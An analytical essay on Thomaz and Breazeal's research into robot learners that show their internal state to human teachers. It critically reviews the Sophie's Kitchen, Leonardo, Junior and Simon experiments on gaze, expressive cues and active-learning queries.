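# Thomaz and Breazeal on robot learners that show their teachers what they know

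## The argument for a learner that shows its state

In socially guided machine learning, designers study how ordinary people teach, and they build robots and software that learn from that kind of teaching. Most machine learning depends on a specialist, who picks the data, defines success and decides when training is over. A household robot would have to learn new tasks from its residents, who probably know nothing about algorithms but have been teaching other people and learning from them since infancy.

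Cynthia Breazeal, who led the Personal Robots Group at the MIT Media Lab, developed the approach in the mid-2000s with her doctoral student Andrea Thomaz, who later joined the Georgia Institute of Technology. They first set out the argument in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2005) and returned to it in a conference paper, *Transparency and Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006). Thomaz's MIT thesis, also titled *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), presents the argument at full length.

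The argument is about transparency, which here means that a learner communicates its internal state to its teacher while it is still learning. The state may be what the machine knows, what it is attending to or what it is unsure of. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A good teacher keeps a mental model of the learner, a working picture of what the learner knows and how it learns, and adjusts the instruction to fit.
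2. People who teach a machine also form such a model, from the way the machine behaves.
3. An ordinary learning algorithm gives them little to go on.
4. Gaze, hesitation and facial expression are signals that people can read without training.
5. So a machine that shows its state through such signals will be taught better and will learn better.

### Teachers, children and shared activity

Thomaz bases her picture of the good teacher on research in child development. Its central idea is scaffolding, which she takes from the psychologists Lev Vygotsky and Patricia Greenfield. An adult breaks a new skill into manageable steps and supports the child through them, so that the child can do something it could not have done alone. Parents, for instance, first treat almost any noise as conversation and expect more later. They also put the important object close to the child's face or within its reach.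 To help at the right level, the adult has to know how far the child has progressed, and children supply much of that information themselves. By two months, infants take turns in exchanges with their mothers, and studies that Thomaz cites found that the infant sets the pace, starting and stopping the exchange by gesture and gaze.

For adults, Thomaz draws on work on joint activity. Philip Cohen and colleagues analysed conversations in which an expert talked a novice through assembling a device. The experts elaborated when they believed the novice had not understood, and the pair confirmed when a step was complete. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that in a shared cooperative activity, each party must respond to the other and be committed both to the activity and to supporting the other's part in it. Thomaz treats teaching as an activity of this kind, in which the learner is responsible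 for keeping the teacher informed.

Bratman's work can give the argument only limited support, because he analyzes a concept, and a program that updates a table of numbers has no commitments in his sense. But the argument requires only that a human teacher watch the learner and respond to what it does, whether or not the machine is committed to anything. Researchers can observe whether people behave that way towards a machine.

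### How Sophie learns to bake a cake

Thomaz and Breazeal built a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen. Sophie is a simulated robot standing between a shelf, a table and an oven. The kitchen holds flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, and Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use one object on another. Sophie must bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in the bowl, mixing them with the spoon, transferring the batter to the tray and putting the tray in the oven. One successful sequence that Thomaz lists takes 28 actions.

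Sophie learns by reinforcement learning. A program of this kind tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Sophie's version, Q-learning, keeps a number called a Q-value for each action in each state of the kitchen. The Q-value estimates how much reward that action will lead to, with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones. After every action the program corrects the estimate:

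Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *r* the reward received and *s′* the state that the action led to. The "max" term is the value of the best action available from the new state. The learning rate α, set at 0.3, determines how far each experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ, set at 0.75, determines how much future rewards count. If a Q-value starts at zero and the values for the next state are still zero, a reward of 1 raises it to 0.3, and a second such reward raises it to 0.51. Sophie is more likely to choose actions with higher Q-values, but the choice is partly random so that it keeps exploring.

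Most of the reward comes from the human player, who drags the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one and can send any value between −1 and 1 at any moment. The game adds a small penalty for every state short of the goal, and a penalty of −1 for a "disaster" such as putting the eggs in the oven, after which the kitchen resets. Players can also click on an object before sending a reward, to tell Sophie that the message is about that object. The program handles these object-specific rewards like any others, and Thomaz and Breazeal included the option only to find out what players would try to say with it.

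### What 18 players did

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal reported the first study in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. Eighteen people trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary, and an experimenter then tested whether Sophie could bake the cake alone. All but one succeeded. The instructions described the rewards as positive or negative feedback on something Sophie had already done.

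Players gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the ratio rose over the first three quarters of training, until many were rewarding nearly every move. The researchers had expected players to tire of giving feedback, because feedback had fallen off over time in an earlier study of a program that learned from its users. In interviews, players said they had given more rewards once they concluded that the rewards were working. Many described Sophie as a learner that improved in sudden stages. This is a fair description of how Q-learning looks from outside, because its results tend to show only when the agent starts again after a failure.

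Many players tried the object-specific rewards early and then gave them up, correctly explaining that the rewards "did not seem to be working".

Players also ignored the rule that rewards were for past actions. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, when Sophie had done nothing useful with it. The researchers interpreted these rewards as guidance about what the learner should attend to or do next. The program could not treat them as guidance and credited them to Sophie's last action, so a player who meant "take the bowl" may well have reinforced a pointless turn towards the shelf.

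The abandoned object rewards are decent evidence that people model the machines they teach, since players noticed that a tool had no effect, said so, and stopped using it. The rising reward ratio is weaker evidence, because Sophie was improving over the same period, and a learner that does more things right gives its teacher more to praise. Players were also getting used to the mouse. Thomaz and colleagues call the interview support for their own explanation "anecdotal". The sample was small, and a software error cut four sessions short, so some of the analyses rest on 13 people. Players also rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, which the researchers considered above average, while the argument is supposed to hold for people with no such experience.

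A more serious limitation is that every player had the same Sophie, which did not deliberately display its state. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, the group's project page, reports that players adjusted their rewards and concludes that an agent should make its state visible, for instance by gaze, to get the best training. This is a reasonable design hunch, but the study had no comparison group. It can show that people look for signs of how a learner works, but not what they would do if given more of them.

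The results could also count against the argument. Players arrived at a roughly correct model of Q-learning with no display at all, so perhaps they didn't need one. The best reply is that players who could see from the first minute that their rewards were registering might have timed them better. Thomaz and colleagues point out that Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones, but their players gave more rewards later, as they grew confident that rewarding helped. On the evidence of these 18 sessions, the benefit of a display remains a conjecture.

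### What the teacher cannot see, and what a glance could add

Thomaz calls the ordinary arrangement a "black box". Suppose that Sophie is facing the shelf, and that its Q-value for picking up the flour is 0.5 while every other action's is near zero. Sophie picks up the flour. Now suppose that four actions all have Q-values close to 0.1, and Sophie again picks up the flour. The player sees the same movement both times, although advice would help only in the second case.

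The effect of a reward is just as hard to see. A reward changes Sophie's choice in a given state only when Sophie gets back to that state, and the kitchen has something like 10,000 states with between two and seven actions available in each. Thomaz and Breazeal suspected that this helps to explain a further oddity of the study, that nearly 70 percent of the rewards were positive, with most players leaning that way even in the first quarter, when Sophie was doing most things wrong. A punishment that changes nothing on the screen looks like a punishment the agent has ignored, and people may stop bothering. (They also thought players might simply be encouraging Sophie, as one would a child.)

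A teacher who has watched an action can reward it, but to guide the next one well, the teacher has to know what the learner is about to do or which options it is choosing between. The fact that 15 players tried to guide Sophie is therefore probably a better argument for transparency than the rising reward ratio, although the researchers emphasized the ratio more when they wrote about mental models.

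Thomaz and Breazeal proposed that a learner show its state through gesture, gaze and hesitation rather than by printing its Q-values on the screen, which few untrained people would know how to use. They chose these signals from research on infants and on the functions of gaze in conversation. People can usually tell what someone is likely to reach for from where that person is looking, and they take a pause as a sign of indecision. The machine needs a body with a recognisable front to give these signals, but the body can be a drawn one. A later version of Sophie turned towards the objects it was choosing between before it acted.

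One objection is that a child's signals may not carry over to a machine. A child hesitates because of doubt, and adults have long practice in reading that hesitation. A robot may pause because a sensor has failed or a processor is slow. Its pauses track uncertainty only if a programmer made them do so, and the teacher has to trust that connection. A misleading signal could do harm by giving the teacher a wrong mental model of the robot and more confidence in that model.

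Breazeal (2009), in *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people*, acknowledges a "fundamental mismatch" between the social abilities of robots and those of people, but argues that people make up the difference. She had earlier built Kismet, a robot with an expressive face, and given it some of the cues people use to manage a conversation, such as making eye contact and raising the eyebrows when ready to let the other person speak. People talking to Kismet slowed down to a pace the robot could handle, with fewer interruptions and awkward pauses. They also read its emotional expressions much as they would a person's.

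This is evidence that people respond to such cues in a machine. It doesn't fully show that they can read a learner's cues, because a cue about whose turn it is to speak is much simpler than one about what a learner has understood. Facial signals are ambiguous even between people. The psychological research that Thomaz used in designing a robot's expressions connects raised eyebrows with attention, novelty and uncertainty, which call for different responses from a teacher. People can plausibly read these signals in general, but a designer would still have to check each one.

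### Better teaching and better learning

The argument concludes with two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that transparency improves the teaching by making the teacher's messages fit the learner's needs more closely. For example, the teacher may give more guidance when the learner is undecided and less when it already has a clear preference. The second is that this better teaching improves the learning, so that the machine masters the task in fewer actions or with fewer failures, or performs better when tested alone. Researchers check the first claim by examining what the teacher sends, and the second by examining what the machine can do.

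The MIT group tended to combine the claim that transparency changes teaching with the claim that it improves learning. Thomaz writes in her abstract that transparency affects the instruction a machine receives, "which in turn positively impacts the learning process". Thomaz and Breazeal expected Sophie's gaze to produce a "better learning environment for the machine". That phrase could cover either claim, though strictly the teacher supplies the environment and the learner may or may not benefit from it. The group's MIT Media Lab project page, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, also describes a single process, in which teacher and learner shape each other's behaviour so that learning becomes more efficient and effective.

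Teaching can improve without improving learning, for several reasons. The algorithm may be unable to use what the teacher sends. In the first version of Sophie, a perfectly aimed and timed hint about the bowl would still have been recorded as praise for the previous action. Showing its state also takes the robot time. A robot that looks around before each move may make fewer wrong moves but take longer overall, and a human teacher's patience is limited. The extra guidance may also be accurate and usable but cover only what the robot would have discovered a few steps later.

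Faster learning does not prove that the teaching improved. In a later experiment with 97 online players, Thomaz changed Sophie's response to punishment so that the agent reversed its last action wherever it could. Average failures during training fell from 6.94 to 4.37. Part of that gain presumably came from the new rule, which would keep Sophie away from disasters however the player behaved. But the researchers had also hoped that the reversal would make Sophie look more responsive and so change how people used their rewards. The failure count alone does not show how much each effect contributed. To test the whole argument, an experimenter would have to keep the algorithm and the teacher's means of communication fixed, vary only whether the learner shows its state, and measure both the teacher's messages and the learning.

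## Experiments in which the robot displays its state unasked

Thomaz came close to testing the effect of such displays alone with an online version of Sophie's Kitchen. She kept the learning rule and the players' means of communication the same, but made Sophie look at objects before acting for one group of players. The MIT group had already tried a larger set of signals on a physical robot, Leonardo, and Thomaz later tried a single signal on a small robot called Junior.

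### How Sophie looks before it acts

Because players had tried to use rewards as guidance, Thomaz added a separate way to give guidance. Right-clicking an object draws a yellow square around it, which means roughly "pay attention to this". The signal has an effect only while Sophie is facing the object, and players can't mark a place such as the oven.

Before each move, the program goes through these steps:

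1. It finds the action with the highest Q-value in the current state, together with every other action whose Q-value lies within a fixed bound, β, of the highest.
2. It takes these actions one by one and turns Sophie towards the object of each for one second.
3. If the player has marked an object by then, it chooses at random among the actions that involve that object.
4. If the player has marked nothing, it chooses in its usual, partly random way.
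5. Sophie acts, and after a short delay for the player's reward the program updates the Q-value.

In the comparison group Sophie also waited for guidance, but for a fixed 1.5 seconds and without looking at anything.

Thomaz had shortened the online task by removing the bowl and the spoon, so Sophie has to put the tray on the table, add flour and eggs, and put the tray in the oven. Suppose Sophie is facing the shelf with all three objects on it, and β is 0.05. The Q-values are 0.10 for picking up the tray, 0.09 for picking up the flour, 0.08 for picking up the eggs, 0.09 for turning right and −0.10 for turning left. Four of these values are within β of the highest. Sophie looks at the tray, the flour and the eggs for a second each and then, without guidance, picks up the tray about one time in four. If the player right-clicks the tray during those three seconds, Sophie is certain to pick it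 up. Later in training, picking up the tray may have a Q-value of 0.5 while every other action is near zero. Sophie then looks only at the tray, for one second, and picks it up.

In the first case, turning right was also an option, but Sophie didn't indicate it with a look because a turn has no object to look at. If turning left and turning right were the only two good options, Sophie would look at nothing and move as promptly as if only one were good. This has little effect on guidance, since players couldn't guide a turn anyway. But it limits what players can learn about Sophie, because turns are common. They make up 10 of the 28 actions in Thomaz's sample solution to the full task.

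### Did players guide at better moments?

Thomaz recruited players through MIT mailing lists and craigslist, offered them entry in a $100 raffle, and randomly assigned them to the conditions. Judging by the degrees of freedom in her tests, 53 players took part. She sorted each player's guidance messages by the number of roughly equal actions Sophie was choosing between, and called three or more "high" uncertainty and three or fewer "low". Players who saw Sophie look around gave 48 percent of their guidance at high uncertainty, compared with 36 percent for the other group (t(51) = 1.96, p = .027). They gave 79 percent at low uncertainty, compared with 85 percent for the other group (t(51) = −2.22, p = .015). Thomaz concludes that the looks helped players give more guidance when Sophie needed it and less when it didn't.

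The difference is in the predicted direction, but the statistics make the evidence for it look slightly stronger than it is. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the direction the researcher expects. This is defensible because she had stated the hypothesis, but two-tailed tests would double the p-values, putting the result for high uncertainty just above the usual threshold of .05. The two results are also nearly the same result, because a player who sends a larger share of messages at one end must send a smaller share at the other.

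Moments with exactly three options count in both classes, which is why the percentages add up to more than 100. When these moments are counted separately, the share of guidance fell from 64 to 52 percent with fewer than three options, rose from 21 to 27 percent with exactly three, and rose from 15 to 21 percent with four or five. So half of the rise at "high" uncertainty comes from moments with exactly three options. Even players who saw the looks gave most of their guidance when Sophie had only one or two good options.

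The share of guidance given at high uncertainty also depends on how often Sophie was undecided. If sessions in one group happened to be shorter, a larger part of each would have fallen early in training, when the Q-values are still close together. That share would then have risen even if the players' habits were the same. Guidance per opportunity would have been a safer measure.

A harder problem is that the looks varied in length. Sophie spent three seconds looking when it was considering three objects and one second when it was considering one. The version without the looks always waited 1.5 seconds. Even players who ignored the looks would have had more time to click when Sophie was undecided, and this alone might have produced the pattern. Thomaz reasonably treats the delay as part of the signal, but a third group, with a Sophie that paused for the same varying times while staring ahead,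 would have shown whether the direction of the gaze added anything.

Later work with Leonardo, in which people taught the robot to operate a panel with a lever, a toggle and a button, offers some evidence that the gaze itself affects how people teach. According to Breazeal, teachers waited for the robot to look back at them before giving the next cue, moved their cue to whatever the robot was already looking at, or tried to draw its gaze elsewhere. They also gave more guidance when it looked back and forth between several options. Extra time can't easily explain why people would line up their cues with the robot's gaze. But Breazeal gives no figures, so we can't tell from these observations how large the effect is.

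### The missing comparison of learning speed

These results all concern the teaching. Thomaz found that guidance speeds up learning in a separate laboratory study, in which neither group's Sophie looked around. Players who could send both guidance and rewards needed 368 actions on average to teach Sophie to bake the cake, against 816 for players who could send only rewards, and their Sophies failed 11.8 times rather than 18.9. Thomaz reports no such comparison for the gaze experiment, although the game's log recorded every disaster and every finished cake. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 journal version of the Sophie studies, also gives the timing of guidance as the result of the gaze experiment. That summary mentions faster learning only for guidance and for the version of Sophie that reverses a punished action.

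The guidance study compared learning with and without the guidance channel, so it does not show whether gaze helps. On its page about the game, the MIT Media Lab recommends gaze and then states that an agent designed around people's habits learns "more quickly and effectively", which a reader could easily take as evidence for gaze. Gaze only moved some messages from one kind of moment to another, and how much that helps depends on which messages help the agent learn.

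Guidance is most obviously useful when several options are tied, since one click replaces a guess. But a narrow set of options shows only that Sophie has a clear preference, which can be wrong. If badly timed rewards have made picking up the eggs look best when Sophie needs the tray, Sophie will look at the eggs for one second and take them. A player who has learned to leave a confident Sophie alone would miss a moment when guidance matters a lot. A more attentive player would see the look and step in, but would have less time to do so than the other Sophie's player. Only comparing the two groups' actions and failures could show which tendency was stronger.

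### Leonardo and the three buttons

Leonardo is a humanoid robot with 65 degrees of freedom, more than 20 of them in its face, and Thomaz describes many expressive cues for it. It perks its ears when someone starts to speak, and leans forward with a hand to its ear if the speech software cannot interpret the words. When it performs a task it has only tentatively learned, it glances repeatedly between the teacher and the object. In a version that explores on its own, a surprised face means the program has detected something new and is setting it up as a task to learn. A look of concentration means it is practising a task it already knows. These expressions last two or three seconds. Thomaz first had the face show the robot's general emotional state all the time, but it stayed close to average and looked dull.

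In *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005) tested a smaller set of cues. They asked 21 people to teach the robot Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons, check that it knew them, and have it turn them all on. Leonardo ran without a hidden operator, and it sometimes failed to detect a pointing gesture or misrecognised a phrase. For half the participants, it looked where they pointed, followed their faces, blinked, shifted its posture, and shrugged or looked puzzled when something went wrong. For the others, it stared straight ahead except for a glance at a button just before pressing or pointing to it, and it nodded or shook its head only when asked a direct question.

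The researchers discarded three sessions, which left nine in each group. Thomaz's thesis gives these averages:

| | With the cues | Without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 105 s | 176 s |
| The same, in sessions with at most one error | 90 s | 82 s |
| The same, in sessions with two or more errors | 112 s | 293 s |
| Time to label the buttons | 57 s | 125 s |
| Requests to point to a button | 1.4 | 6.9 |

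The difference in total time was not significant (one-tailed p = .082). Thomaz gives more weight to the sessions with two or more errors, where the difference was large and significant (one-tailed p = .008). In sessions with few errors, the cues saved no time.

Without the cues, a labelling error could go unnoticed until Leonardo failed to press the right button, and the person then had to work out why. With the cues, people could see at once that Leonardo was looking at the wrong button. Some made use of the mistake. If they had meant to label the blue button but saw Leonardo looking at the red one, they would point to the red one and name it instead.

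The comparison rests on very few people, however. The averages are consistent only if six of the nine sessions with the cues and four of the nine without them had two or more errors, so the strongest result comes from ten sessions. The comparison also groups sessions by errors made during the experiment, so the people in the two high-error groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would otherwise have evened out. One error can lead to others, and a long session leaves more time for them, so having two or more errors is partly a measure of how badly the session went. Nothing suggests that the cues kept people out of the high-error group, since more sessions with cues than without fell into it. The cues seem to have kept sessions with several errors from reaching eleven, the most in any session.

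Breazeal and colleagues had reported slightly different numbers a year earlier, apparently for the same 18 sessions. They divided the sessions into three groups by number of errors and found a time saving even in the group with the fewest errors, 64 seconds against 82. The thesis gives 90 seconds instead of 64, without explaining the change. In groups this small, moving one session or recounting one error can change an average a lot, so neither figure is very reliable.

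Making the task difficult on purpose is a better way to test whether such cues help most in difficult sessions. Admoni, Weng and colleagues (2016) did this in *Robot nonverbal behavior improves task performance in difficult collaborations* by giving people more steps to memorize or by interrupting them. The robot's nonverbal behaviour made little difference when the task was easy, but it helped people remember more and finish sooner when the task was hard. That makes the Leonardo pattern more believable, although the study measured recall and task completion, not how well people taught a robot.

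The experiment also doesn't show which of Leonardo's cues helped. The teacher can see what the robot has registered when it follows a pointing finger, and that something failed when it shrugs, but can learn neither from its blinking. Leonardo's gaze also affected how fast people taught. They held their gesture until Leonardo looked at the button and dropped it when the robot looked back at them. Without this cue, people pointed and spoke at normal adult speed, often too fast for the camera. They were quicker when the camera did keep up. In sessions with at most one error, labelling took 25 seconds without the cues and 41 with them. So some of the benefit may have come from slowing the teacher down, which a written instruction to point slowly might also have achieved.

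The comparison robot was not quite neutral either. Participants facing the unresponsive Leonardo often looked confused and tried to catch its eye. A face with large eyes that doesn't respond when someone points may be worse than no face, in which case the experiment partly measured the harm done by an unresponsive face.

The requests to point are probably the best evidence in the study. They cover all 18 sessions, the difference is significant (p = .015), and they record something the teacher did. People who could see where Leonardo was looking had less need to ask "Can you point to the red button?" and could continue the lesson. Leonardo is also the only one of the three machines whose time to successful teaching was measured both with and without the display. The learning was very simple, since the robot only had to attach a name to an object, and most of the difficulty was in seeing and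 hearing the teacher. The result is good evidence that a display can repair communication, but it is less relevant to a learner like Sophie, which receives every message perfectly and still needs hundreds of actions to work out what to do.

In a questionnaire, participants who saw the cues said they understood the robot's state better, though they did not rate the interaction as more effective. One item was about whether it was clear when the robot was confused. The robot without the cues never showed confusion, so answers to this item largely reflect which robot the participant had met. A malfunction in one session was more informative. Leonardo nodded by accident after the participant had named a button. The participant took the nod as confirmation and needed longer than usual to discover that the robot had not learned the name.

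### Junior looks up

Thomaz and Cakmak reduced the display to one movement in *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers* (2009). Junior was a tabletop robot about ten inches high, with two arms and a webcam for a head. It learned what happens when it pokes or grasps objects, such as a ball rolling, a box opening or a block tipping over. Fourteen people placed five objects in front of it, one at a time. Junior could not act if an object was somewhere it could not centre in its view. When this happened, it raised its head towards the person's face and lowered it again for half the teachers, and did nothing for the rest. The teachers had no warning that Junior might look at them.

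Thomaz and Cakmak measured how long people took to respond to such an error, after subtracting each person's normal pace. The average was 11.69 seconds with the look and 13.57 without it, but the difference was not significant (t(95) = −0.65). When they removed one outlier from the group that saw the look, that group's average fell to 5.93 seconds and the difference became significant (t(72) = −2.58, p < .05). They attributed the outlier to distractions and the number of errors in that person's session, and left confirmation to future work.

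Removing that person lowered the degrees of freedom by 23, so one person accounted for 23 of the 97 errors in the analysis. Junior looked up at this person again and again without the problem going away, and researchers testing whether the look helps should be slow to exclude such a case. The analysis also treats each error as an independent observation, though only 12 people produced them all, so even the significant result is less secure than it appears. Perhaps more telling is that two people in the other group stopped and asked the experimenter for help because nothing was happening, while nobody who saw the look did so.

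Thomaz and Cakmak did not test whether the look improved learning. They trained classifiers on the examples people had provided and compared them with classifiers trained on 756 systematically arranged trials. The human examples were better for teaching rare effects such as rolling and opening. But the researchers pooled the examples from both groups of teachers and did not compare what Junior could learn from each group.

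Every teacher Junior looked at noticed the look, and they generally responded correctly by moving the object. But when asked when Junior had looked at them, none could say exactly what the problem was. They said that it couldn't see the object or that it was confused.

In the original argument, a display works by giving the teacher a better mental model, and these teachers did well with a very rough one. They knew that the robot was stuck and that the problem involved the object, which was enough because moving the object was nearly the only thing they could do. A player who sees Sophie look from the flour to the tray is in a similar position. Someone who knows the recipe and recognizes indecision can choose a useful click without knowing how Q-learning works. At least for moment-to-moment help, then, a display can convey less than Thomaz's account of the good teacher suggests. There is less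 reason to expect that a glance will help people decide what to teach next, or notice that the robot has confidently learned the wrong thing, because they would need to know what the robot has understood, which Junior's look did not show.

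## Studies in which the robot asks questions

A robot can also reveal what it doesn't know by asking about it. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples it wants labelled and presents them to the teacher as queries. In her 2006 thesis, Thomaz granted that a query is a kind of transparency, but objected that in existing systems it did not guide what the teacher did next, and that the algorithm controlled the interaction without regard to what an ordinary person could supply. Four years later, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, called active learning "inherently transparent", because each question reveals where the learner is uncertain. Crystal Chao and Maya Cakmak were doctoral students at Georgia Tech, where Thomaz now had her own laboratory.

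The two views are compatible, since teachers can learn something about the learner from its question and still have little to decide. When Sophie looked from the flour to the tray, the player had to work out what to do, but a teacher can correctly answer a robot that asks whether an object is a house without any mental model of the robot. So a robot that asks questions may learn better because it chooses good examples itself, even if people's unprompted teaching is no better than before.

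### How Simon chooses a question

Chao and colleagues used Simon, a humanoid robot that has no legs and whose ears light up in different colours. Its teachers had 24 paper cutouts, one for each combination of four colours, three shapes and two sizes. They placed one piece above another to make a figure and told Simon whether it was, say, a "snowman", which is a small circle above a large one. The pieces allow 24 × 23 = 552 figures.

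Simon keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far. Chao and colleagues illustrate this with single pieces and the concept "red":

1. The teacher shows a small red circle and labels it positive. Seven hypotheses fit: the concept could be "red", "small", "circle", any two of these together, or all three.
2. The teacher shows a small green circle and labels it negative. This leaves "red", "small red", "red circle" and "small red circle".
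3. A large red circle is positive, which leaves "red" and "red circle".
4. A small red square is positive, which leaves only "red".

Simon asks about the object on which the remaining hypotheses disagree most. After step 2, a large red circle is a good choice because it fits two of the four hypotheses, so either answer eliminates half of them. A large red square fits only "red", so a negative answer would eliminate just one. Asking about another small red circle would be useless because it fits all four.

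This is an efficient way to learn, but a good teacher can do better. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, point out that an active learner can never learn faster than a passive one with an ideal teacher. Suppose that a house is a pink triangle above a square, and that the size of either piece and the colour of the square don't matter. The ideal teacher shows five examples: two houses that differ in all three irrelevant features, and three near misses, each wrong in one relevant feature. According to the formulas for such concepts in Cakmak's *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (2012), an active learner that starts from one house needs seven. It doesn't know which features are irrelevant, so it can't safely change several at once.

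### Nine people and a robot that pointed

In the pilot study, Simon could not speak or pick up the pieces. It asked questions by pointing to the upper or lower piece, looking at a group of pieces on the table and lighting its ears in a colour. For example, it asked "Can we put the small red circle here?" by pointing to the lower piece, looking at the small circles and turning its ears red. Seven people taught this version, which also shrugged when it was unsure how to classify a figure. The researchers told them that Simon might try to communicate, but not how. Two people taught a version that neither asked questions nor shrugged.

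Five of the seven people misread the gestures. Some thought Simon was pointing at a shape that mattered, or that its red ears meant anger. They understood that Simon needed more examples, but not which ones.

Simon's average accuracy was 93.75 percent for the two people who understood the gestures, 79.52 percent for the two who saw none and 70.76 percent for the five who misread them. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which falls both when Simon misses real snowmen and when it accepts false ones. None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers grouped people by whether they had understood the gestures only after the experiment, so the two who understood may simply have been more attentive teachers. The seven people who saw the gestures averaged about 77 percent, slightly less than the two who saw none, so the gestures brought no visible benefit as a display for untrained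 people.

One participant's improvement across his sessions is more encouraging. He was one of the two who understood the gestures, but he recognised the queries only when he reached his third concept. He taught the third and fourth perfectly. The other participant taught all four perfectly, so the pair's average of 93.75 percent implies that the first man averaged only about 75 percent on his first two. Practice could explain part of the improvement.

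The people who misread the gestures also chose worse examples. About 30 percent of their demonstrations gave Simon no new information, compared with about 16 percent for the people with the silent robot. Chao and colleagues suggest that the silent robot's teachers knew they had to keep track of the examples themselves and so worked through the features systematically, while the others assumed that Simon was keeping track for them. With groups of five and two people, this explanation is only plausible, but it is what one would expect if an unclear signal gives teachers a wrong mental model and they then teach to fit it.

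Even the two who understood the queries had some reservations about them. One was glad to leave the thinking to Simon, but became "skeptical" when the questions stopped and added examples of his own that turned out to be unnecessary. The other said he wanted to "disobey" the robot and sometimes "gave in" out of "pity". The two people with the silent Simon wished that it could ask questions or tell them what it didn't understand. Chao and colleagues concluded that designers have to attend to the balance of control, meaning how much the teacher and the learner each decide what comes next.

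### Twenty-four people and a robot that spoke

For the next experiment, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had Simon ask questions aloud, such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" An experimenter entered the teachers' spoken commands by hand and checked what the robot's camera had detected, so errors in speech recognition or vision could not affect the lesson.

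Twenty-four people each taught Simon four concepts, one in each of these modes:

- **Silent:** Simon never asked a question.
- **Every turn:** Simon asked a question after every example that the teacher labelled.
- **Conditional:** Simon asked only when the teacher's examples had stopped being informative, or when few informative examples remained.
- **On invitation:** Simon asked only when the teacher said, "Simon, do you have any questions?"

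In every mode people could also test Simon by asking it to classify a figure. Before the first session with questions, the experimenter told them that they didn't have to do what Simon asked. Cakmak reports these averages in her thesis:

| | Silent | Every turn | Conditional | On invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who taught the concept exactly | 6 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
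| Simon's accuracy | 77.81% | 100% | 98.61% | 97.50% |
| Accuracy as teachers estimated it | 88.08% | 95.33% | 94.33% | 91.38% |
| Teaching time | 6.82 min | 5.48 min | 5.70 min | 6.30 min |
| Who had control (1 = teacher, 7 = Simon) | 2.50 | 4.46 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Queries that teachers answered | none asked | 78.82% | 68.61% | 65.55% |

To teach a concept exactly, a teacher must eliminate every hypothesis but the right one. Most people failed to do this without queries, even though the concepts were simple. For example, if a teacher shows only houses with small triangles, Simon cannot rule out the hypothesis that the triangle must be small. Unlike the query algorithm, people lose track of which variations they have covered.

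If a teacher answers all of Simon's questions correctly, the method is bound to arrive at the right concept, so the perfect score in the every-turn mode is not very surprising. The experiment shows that untrained people will answer enough of the questions well enough for the method to work, which the pilot had left in doubt.

The comparison with the silent mode has two flaws. Everyone taught the silent Simon first, so they had some practice before they taught one that asked questions. Each mode also had its own concept: a house for the silent mode, then a snowman, an alien and an ice cream. All four concepts depended on three features, but participants found some more intuitive than others. Practice and an easier concept could have helped raise the number of exact results from 6 to 20 or more, and we can't tell from this design how much they contributed. They are very unlikely to explain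 the whole increase, especially when there is such a clear reason for queries to help. Starting half the participants with a Simon that asked questions, and rotating the concepts among the modes, would have dealt with both problems.

### Did the teachers know Simon better?

Teachers overestimated Simon's performance by about ten percentage points when it asked no questions, and underestimated it by four to six points in the conditions where it did. Cakmak and colleagues conclude that people judged Simon's performance more accurately when it asked questions. They add that overestimating is more dangerous than underestimating because it leads people to stop teaching too early.

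The estimates are weaker evidence of a better mental model than this suggests. Simon reached 100 percent accuracy in the every-turn mode, so any error there had to be an underestimate. The teachers' estimates also differed by only about 7 points across the four modes, while Simon's real accuracy differed by 22. Perhaps people tended to guess about 90 percent whatever happened, and Simon's accuracy was closer to that figure when it asked questions.

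People said they had a clearer picture of what Simon knew when it asked questions. On a seven-point scale, they rated the clarity of their mental model at 4.08 for the silent mode and between 5.08 and 5.17 for the modes with questions. The increase was significant for the conditional and on-invitation modes and narrowly missed significance for the every-turn mode. With that mode, the robot learned perfectly and people found teaching easy, but at least some of them stopped thinking about the lesson. One said that it "turned my brain off" and another "lost track of what I was trying to teach". Thomaz had complained of a similar problem in 2006.

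There is also no clear evidence that people chose better examples of their own. Cakmak and colleagues report that teachers gave roughly the same number of uninformative examples in all four modes. That count is hard to interpret because people kept teaching after Simon had learned the concept, when every further example was uninformative. A fairer test would have counted only the examples that teachers chose themselves before Simon finished learning.

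The extra teaching also took up the time that the queries might have saved. Sessions with queries were shorter on average, but not significantly. Simon's questions revealed gaps in its knowledge, but in the every-turn and conditional modes people still found it hard to tell when no gaps were left. In the on-invitation mode, teachers could check by asking for a question and seeing whether Simon had one. One participant called this "very clear".

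### Who decides what comes next?

Asking after every example shifted control towards Simon, although people still rated the balance only a little past the midpoint (see table). Some enjoyed having so little to do, while others found the constant questioning annoying or said that it "made me feel unnecessary". Asked to choose between the two milder modes, two thirds preferred the one in which they invited the questions.

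Giving teachers this control lowered Simon's accuracy by at most 2.5 points, even though Simon asked only about three questions per session in the milder modes, compared with six or seven in the every-turn mode. But the on-invitation mode depends on the teacher remembering to invite questions, and some people forgot. Four of the 24 people didn't reach an exact result. Cakmak and colleagues think that this mode suits expert teachers, and that novices may need a robot that asks questions uninvited, even if they like it less.

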